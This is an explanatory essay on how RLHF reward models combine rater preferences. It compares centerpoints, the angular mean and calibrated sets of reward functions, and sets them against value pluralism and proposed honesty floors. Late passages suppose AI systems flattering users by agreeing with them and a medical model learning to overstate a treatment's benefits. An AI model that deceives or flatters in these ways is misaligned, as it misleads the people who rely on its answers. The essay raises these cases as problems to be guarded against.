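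When raters split 60/40 into opposed camps, the angular mean is 72° from the majority's vector and 108° from the minority's. It agrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons and with the minority on the other 40%.

Every exact centerpoint fails this test because it lies on the line between the camps. It therefore either always ranks the same camp's preferred response higher or gives all responses equal scores. The angular mean lies off that line and has a Tukey depth of zero. It does qualify under depth for directions, which uses only halfspaces through the origin, but so does every other direction.

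If the camps are 170° apart instead of 180°, some exact centerpoints are proportional. But for unit vectors, these points make up less than 1% of the line segment between the camps, and the depth guarantee doesn't favor them.

In other cases, the two goals conflict. With two features, an exact centerpoint must agree with every preference held by more than two thirds of the raters, so if raters split 90/10, it always agrees with the 90%. Proportionality requires agreeing with the other 10% on a tenth of the comparisons, so no single vector can meet both goals.

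### What does the angular mean cost?

In the 60/40 example, the angular mean is about (0.31, 0.95) or (0.31, −0.95). Most of its weight is on warmth, which no rater cares about. Warmth in effect decides at random which camp wins each comparison, with odds that favour the majority. This is fair over many random comparisons, but RLHF trains a language model to produce responses that earn high rewards. With the first vector, training would push the model mainly towards warmth and partly towards the majority's view, which gives the minority nothing it wants.

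The result also depends on the symmetry assumption. If differences in warmth between responses are typically a tenth as large as differences on the disputed feature, the minority wins only 9.5% of comparisons instead of 40%. Rescaling the features first could reduce this problem. In the researchers' tests with uneven distributions, the angular mean remained proportional.

Baharav and colleagues compared the angular mean with other rules on three datasets: choices about self-driving cars from 137 countries, with one vector per country; choices about kidney patients from the 404 people in *Moral Change or Noise?*; and choices about food donations from 19 people. On the original data, voters mostly agreed and the choice of rule hardly mattered, with the arithmetic and angular means within 1.2° of each other.

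To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only two features from each dataset, such as a patient's history of alcoholism and criminal record. The table gives the worst-served voter's agreement divided by that voter's entitlement, so any score below 1 violates proportionality. The last column gives the angular mean's score as a share of comparisons.

| Two-feature data | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median | Angular mean | Worst-served voter's agreement with the angular mean |
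|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| Kidney patients | 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0.8% |
| Food donations | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 15% |

Among the rules that use a single vector, only the angular mean met the proportionality standard on all three datasets, although the geometric median did better on the kidney data. But the standard is weak when each voter counts as a separate group. With 404 voters, each is entitled to agree with the outcomes of only 0.25% of comparisons, so a rule can pass even if one voter disagrees with nearly all of them.

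The definition also protects a group only if its members have identical vectors. If 600 of 1,500 raters form a camp with slightly different vectors, each is formally entitled to 1/1,500 of the comparisons. In another test on small, sharply divided samples, the angular mean's score rose roughly in line with the number of voters. The worst-served voter therefore kept a fairly constant share of comparisons, which suggests that the angular mean also helps camps whose members aren't identical. The researchers didn't test a centerpoint.

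### What protection does a centerpoint give a minority?

A defender of centerpoints could reply that they at least protect any group that makes up more than a fraction β of the raters, because the remaining raters are too few to force a decision even if they all agree. With eight features and 1,500 raters, an exact centerpoint protects any group of 167 or more in this way.

The centerpoint guarantee gives a minority little protection in a single comparison. Suppose 900 raters prefer response a and 600 prefer response b. The 900 can't force an exact centerpoint to favor a, but it still may. The power to block a decision is useful when there is a status quo to fall back on, but a reward model must score one response higher or declare a tie. The same 900 raters can also win every later comparison, because the guarantee requires only that enough raters support each choice, even if they are the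 same people every time.

The guarantee about scores doesn't protect the minority either, because the losing raters can count toward the share it requires. Suppose the centerpoint is the majority's vector, (1, 0), and response a has one more unit of the disputed feature than response b. The lead of a over b is then 1 under the centerpoint and −1 under the minority's vector. The guarantee requires a certain share of raters to have a lead no greater than the centerpoint's, and the 600 losing raters are enough to make up that share.

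## What does value pluralism ask for that one point cannot give?

Every rater in the opposed camps has a settled view, but values can also conflict within one person. Someone who wants an AI system to be both honest and kind may have to choose between the two when it reviews a bad poem they wrote.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic moral values and no "supervalue" to which they all reduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) separates it from relativism, because pluralists don't have to think that all value systems are equally true. Pluralism also differs from disagreement between people. A group can agree completely and still hold several irreducible values, while hedonists, who think only pleasure matters, can disagree about almost everything that produces pleasure.

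In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin defended pluralism by arguing that people have to choose between "ends equally ultimate", such as liberty and equality, and that achieving some means sacrificing others. He objected that if all values fitted on one scale, a moral decision would be "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". A linear reward model works in very nearly this way, since it only multiplies and adds.

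### What fixed weights assume

A rater whose preference vector is (2, 1) over detail and warmth always treats one unit of detail as worth two units of warmth. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that incommensurable values have no common unit, so no such exchange rate exists between them. They can still be comparable, because people can often rank options without being able to measure how far apart they are.

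Some options seem impossible even to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Chang describes such options as "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

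No numerical score can represent a rater who is torn between two responses and stays torn when one is slightly improved. If two responses have equal scores, any improvement to one puts it ahead. Bradley–Terry training also can't distinguish a torn rater from an indifferent one if both pick each response half the time. Their choices would differ only when one response is improved. If the improvement is worth 0.1 points, the indifferent rater should choose the improved response 52.5% of the time and the torn rater still 50%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,500 answers.

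A range of vectors represents the torn rater better than a single vector does. Suppose the range runs from (2, 1) to (1, 2), and one response counts as better only if it scores higher under every vector in the range. Let response a have features (3, 0) and response b have (0, 3). Under (2, 1), a scores 6 and b scores 3. Under (1, 2), a scores 3 and b scores 6, so neither is better. Improving a to (3.2, 0) raises its scores to 6.4 and 3.2, but still neither is better. Philosophers who attribute such cases to vagueness can use the same representation, reading each vector as one way to make "better" precise. But computing a centerpoint requires one vector per rater, so developers have to discard the range before they combine raters' preferences.

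*The Specification Trap* (2025) treats this as a fatal objection to weighted sums. It adds that developers can't avoid the problem by listing the policies that no other policy beats on every value, because the system must eventually choose one, and that choice reintroduces the weights.

That argument applies to anyone who has to act, and most pluralists think people can still choose rationally. Bernard Williams, quoted in the encyclopedia's article on pluralism, held that we can weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without converting both into a third consideration. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but according to Chang he hinted that a stipulated unit might be good enough for practical purposes. Developers could likewise defend a reward model's weights as a working convention.

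A convention of this kind gives no warning when a choice is hard, though. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimize several objectives can't identify incommensurable options at all. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, wants machines to recognize hard choices and hand them to a person, because she thinks the way the options compare never justifies tossing a coin between them. The size of a score gap is no help here. It can be zero for two trivially different responses and large for a hard choice, as when the vector (2, 1) puts a ahead of b by three points. (Wang doubts that asking a person is enough, since many decisions leave no room for it.)

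### Rights and strict priorities

Some values seem to outrank any amount of certain others. In one of Chang's examples, no amount of chocolate makes up for losing the use of one's limbs. Berlin thought a free society needs frontiers that no majority may cross, and he counted torture and conviction without trial among the violations.

Suppose one feature counts leaks of private information and another measures helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 10. Weights of −11 and 1 are enough to make privacy a strict priority, because even the most helpful response can't make up for one leak. If helpfulness has no upper limit, 12 units of it outweigh a leak, and a larger penalty only raises the number of units needed. Partial leaks cause the same problem even on the limited scale, because a tenth of a leak lowers the score by 1.1 points and two units of helpfulness outweigh it. RLHF trains the language model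 to find high-scoring responses, so it is likely to find these trade-offs.

A centerpoint can preserve a large penalty that nearly all raters support, because the vectors with a weight of −11 or below on leaks and between 0 and 1 on helpfulness form a convex set. But with eight features, support from 80% of the raters doesn't guarantee that the centerpoint will preserve the penalty.

Scaling the vectors to length one makes this problem worse. The vector (−1000, 1) becomes roughly (−1, 0.001), so a rater who cares about helpfulness whenever privacy isn't at stake has little influence on the group's decision about helpfulness. It is simpler to add a constraint that rejects any response that leaks private information, then use the reward model to choose among the rest.

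### Weights that depend on the mix

Adding more of a good thing can make the whole worse. A joke that improves a birthday message can ruin a letter of condolence. Chang argues that values form "organic unities", in which the balance matters as well as the amounts, so extra pleasure might not improve a life that already has too much of it.

A linear reward can handle this if it has a separate feature for jokes on sad occasions. A large language model's features may already include such a feature, but developers who work from a short list of named qualities would have to add it. Adding an interaction feature for every pair of eight features brings the total to 36. This describes each person's values more realistically but weakens the guarantee about the group. The share of raters who must agree on a comparison to guarantee that an exact centerpoint agrees with them rises from 8/9 to 36/37,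 and among 1,500 raters the centerpoint's minimum depth falls from 167 raters to 41.

Value monists, who believe in a single supervalue, also face a version of this problem. If that value is pleasure, for example, it isn't linear in the number of doughnuts eaten, because the tenth gives less pleasure than the first.

### How much people care

Suppose a reward model has one feature, and 51 raters give it a weight of 0.1 while 49 give it −10. The centerpoint is the median, 0.1, so 51 raters who hardly care overrule 49 who care strongly. The mean is −4.85, which has the same sign as the weight the 49 gave.

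The mean isn't obviously right, since the lengths of fitted vectors may not measure how much people care. There is also a moral objection to adding up intensities. Chang recounts John Rawls's view that a benefit to one person can't compensate another for a hardship. A pluralist could accept that view and still dislike the median's result, perhaps because the 49 are defending something they have a right to. Neither the direction nor the length of their vectors records whether they have that right.

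### Why people judge as they do

Two raters may mark down a response that recommends a herbal remedy, one because they believe the remedy is toxic and the other because they think AI systems shouldn't recommend treatments at all. Their vectors could be identical. If a trial then finds the remedy safe, only the first rater would change their mind, but developers who kept just the vectors couldn't tell which vector to update.

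Developers could ask raters what they would prefer if a belief of theirs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, call this a partial improvement, because raters' existing beliefs can still influence their answers.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) asks that a system not simply mirror a user's contested claim, and that if it changes its position, the user be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or to please them. These are behaviours within the conversation itself. A better aggregator wouldn't produce them, although a reward model could encourage them if raters judged whole conversations.

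### When everyone agrees on something with a gap in it

Suppose a feature runs from −1 for a response that argues against assisted dying to 1 for one that argues in favour. Every rater thinks the system should take a clear stance, so half give the feature a weight of at least 1 and the other half give it a weight of at most −1.

A weight of zero violates the one condition that every rater's vector satisfies, yet it has a depth of one half, which makes it an exact centerpoint and a Tukey median. The centerpoint theorem allows this because it guarantees that agreement is preserved only on convex sets, and the set of acceptable weights has a gap in the middle. The unanimity guarantee doesn't apply either, because the condition is about the weight and not about any pair of responses. If all the raters have different weights, the Tukey medians are exactly the interval from the innermost rater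 on one side to the innermost rater on the other, and only its two endpoints can satisfy the condition.

The mean can fail in the same way. Choosing the deepest of the raters' own vectors would keep a clear stance, but it would overrule half the raters on which stance to take.

Part of the problem is the list of features. If stance is the only feature, no weight can describe someone who prefers a clear argument for the other side to a vague answer. Any positive weight scores the vague answer at zero and the opposing argument below zero. Adding a clarity feature, equal to 1 for either argument and 0 for the vague answer, solves this.

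| Weights on stance and clarity | Argues for | Argues against | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), half the raters | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2), the other half | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 2), an exact centerpoint | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The shared wish for clarity is now a unanimous preference between responses, and every centerpoint preserves it. The centerpoint in the table still doesn't determine which argument to give. Developers can add the right feature only if they already know what the raters agree on.

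### Three kinds of pluralism in AI

Researchers on "pluralistic alignment" usually distinguish three aims, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024.

Under *Overton pluralism*, a response presents the range of reasonable views. A single centerpoint can support this if the features measure breadth and the raters reward it. If each rater instead prefers an argument for their own side, a point's depth does not make it favour a response that covers both sides.

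*Steerable pluralism* lets a user choose the perspective. A centerpoint is a single vector and can't change from user to user. But the reward model scores the response together with the prompt, so raters can reward responses that follow a request to explain something as a Catholic theologian would. In principle, this makes a centerpoint steerable by instruction. However, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* cites evidence that models asked to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

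A centerpoint does worst at *distributional pluralism*, in which the system's answers vary in the same proportions as people's views. Take two responses that the language model found equally likely before RLHF. After ideal training, the odds between them are

e^(gap/τ),

where gap is the difference in their rewards and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. A 60/40 split of answers needs a gap of 0.41τ, and a 90/10 split needs 2.20τ. But if raters form two directly opposed camps, the Tukey median is the larger camp's vector whether that camp has 60% of the raters or 90%. The gap is the same in both cases, so the odds can't match both splits.

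Matching the population isn't always a good aim. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* accepts that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on very contested questions, and Kazeev and Phan object to a system that reproduces misogyny as often as it occurs.

All three aims concern what the system produces. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) contrasts them with procedural pluralism, which is about who has authority over the categories, the evidence and the method of aggregation. Developers can compute a centerpoint only after somebody has chosen the features and recruited the raters. If nobody included a feature for, say, respect towards the dead, a community that cares about it can't make up for the omission by adding more raters.

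### Keeping several reward functions

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as letting different stakeholders set their own targets instead of requiring a unified one. Pairwise calibration does this with a small set of reward functions whose weights sum to one. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. Developers then train a separate language model on each function. They can show users all the models' answers, let users pick a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights. These options serve the three aims in that order.

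A small set is enough because random samples are fairly representative. If developers draw k raters at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on any comparison is at most 1/(4k), regardless of the number of features. With 25 raters, that limit is 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points. Developers who have already fitted a vector to each rater could therefore keep 25 vectors at random instead of computing one centerpoint. A minority with 10% of the raters would have a 93% chance of supplying at least one of the 25. These figures assume accurate vectors, as the centerpoint guarantee does.

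*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* uses only how the votes divided, so it doesn't require rater identities. It proves that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so its practical method adds one model at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers built sets of eight this way on four datasets, three with human raters and one with scores from models. On unseen prompts, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single one, and the gains tapered off at about six.

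The comparison somewhat favours the sets, because it assumes that a single reward model always assigns 100% probability to the majority's choice. On a 60/40 question, the single model then has a squared error of 0.16, whereas two functions weighted 60% and 40% could have zero error. A single Bradley–Terry model can also represent a 60% preference, though a language model trained hard on its scores would still tend towards one answer. The results do show that the sets learned patterns of disagreement that carried over to new prompts.

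The method requires training and storing several language models instead of one. It also needs more than one rater per comparison, but many public datasets keep only the majority's choice. Because it matches preferences between pairs of responses, it may misrepresent how many people would rank a response first among ten.

### A reward for each person, or for the worst-off

Personalization goes further and gives every user their own reward. It needs data from each user, and methods that use little data have to make strong assumptions about how tastes vary. The gains may be small, since Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights didn't help on real raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* also warns about echo chambers. A personal reward can't protect people who aren't users. If someone wants help harassing a neighbour, the neighbour's preferences don't count.

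Another option is to keep one reward but train to maximize the welfare of the worst-off group. This protects minorities whose preferences the mean or the Tukey median would override, but it can greatly reduce everyone else's welfare. If one response gives 99 groups a reward of 10 and the last group 1, while another gives all 100 groups 1.1, this rule picks the second.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several such rules on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model. The model had to predict how people in different countries answered survey questions from a collection of 2,554, with each country treated as one group. The rules used the lowest group reward, the average, the highest, or an adaptive mixture that gives more influence to groups the model has served badly so far. The adaptive rule scored about 0.99 out of 1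 for fairness on two of the reward measures, and the researchers report that its accuracy remained competitive. They say the lowest-reward rule leaves no group behind but may be too conservative.

The fairness score measures only how equal the groups' rewards are. Two groups with rewards of 0.2 each get a perfect score of 1, while groups with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 get 0.96. Predicting survey answers is also very different from writing responses that people would accept.

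The worst-off rule requires rewards that are comparable between groups, which fitted vectors don't automatically provide. It is also easy to exploit, because whichever group reports the lowest reward decides the outcome. A hostile group can therefore take control by reporting very low rewards for every option.

### What a shared point is still good for

Some behaviour has to be the same for everyone, because it affects people other than the user. A system also needs a default for new users it knows nothing about, and a point deep among the raters' vectors is a reasonable candidate.

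A centerpoint could also set limits within which personal models vary. For any β, the points with a depth of at least β form a convex region. Developers could start at a centerpoint z in this region, move towards a user's own vector θ_u along

z + t(θ_u − z),

and stop at the largest t, up to 1, that stays inside. All the personal models would then respect the same large supermajorities while differing on other comparisons. A user who likes blunt answers could have them without also getting a model that helps with poisoning somebody.

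This follows from the theorem, but the region can be a single point, as it was for the four raters whose vectors formed a four-sided figure, and then the personal models cannot differ. Depth is also hard to check with many features, so developers might have to settle for testing each personal model on the near-unanimous preferences in a large sample of comparisons.

### Should anyone aggregate preferences at all?

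A rule that makes a system follow large supermajorities will do so even when they are wrong. Kazeev and Phan argue that developers shouldn't align AI with aggregated preferences, because majorities often want things that are false or harmful. Raters tend to reward a model for agreeing with them even when it should correct them. Many people also hold views that AI companies publicly reject. For example, UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. If more than eight ninths of a local rater pool preferred responses that endorse hitting children, a reward model using an exact centerpoint over eight features would have to score those responses higher too.

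Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that preferences can't override. Competence is the objective, and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how the system may pursue it. They make honesty a constraint instead of a heavily weighted feature because lies can be useful. A system trained on medical outcomes might learn to overstate a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. If honesty had only a finite weight, a large enough health benefit would justify the lie.

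Above the floor, the proposal leaves plenty of room for pluralism. A system should adapt its language and conventions to the user and present a range of views on real trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation. Someone still has to decide how the system handles those trade-offs by default, so an aggregator is still needed, though it has less to decide.

Critics can object that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be judged by something other than public opinion: accuracy by reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by what the model represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker for competence because, as they acknowledge, somebody must first choose which outcomes count. Educational advice, for example, could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. *Against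 Coercion* (2026) makes the same complaint as Kazeev and Phan, that RLHF rewards whatever wins approval, including confident phrasing and neat formatting. But it questions whether an agreed list of values is available, since even moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists can't agree on one.

Contractualists would have people negotiate standards instead. Kazeev and Phan attribute one such proposal to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in which everyone with a stake in a system helps settle the norms it should follow. They object that parties who accept bribery, for example, could negotiate norms that endorse it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI with what the affected parties would agree to. Working that out in full usually takes too much effort, so the system would use less demanding approximations and match its effort to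 the resources available.

A centerpoint is computed from the positions people held before they talked, so it differs from these approximations even though it might look like one. After a discussion, the raters who split evenly over assisted dying might agree that the system should set out both cases in full and let readers decide. It would be hard to predict from their original vectors that they would accept this compromise, because each of them had asked the system to clearly take their side.
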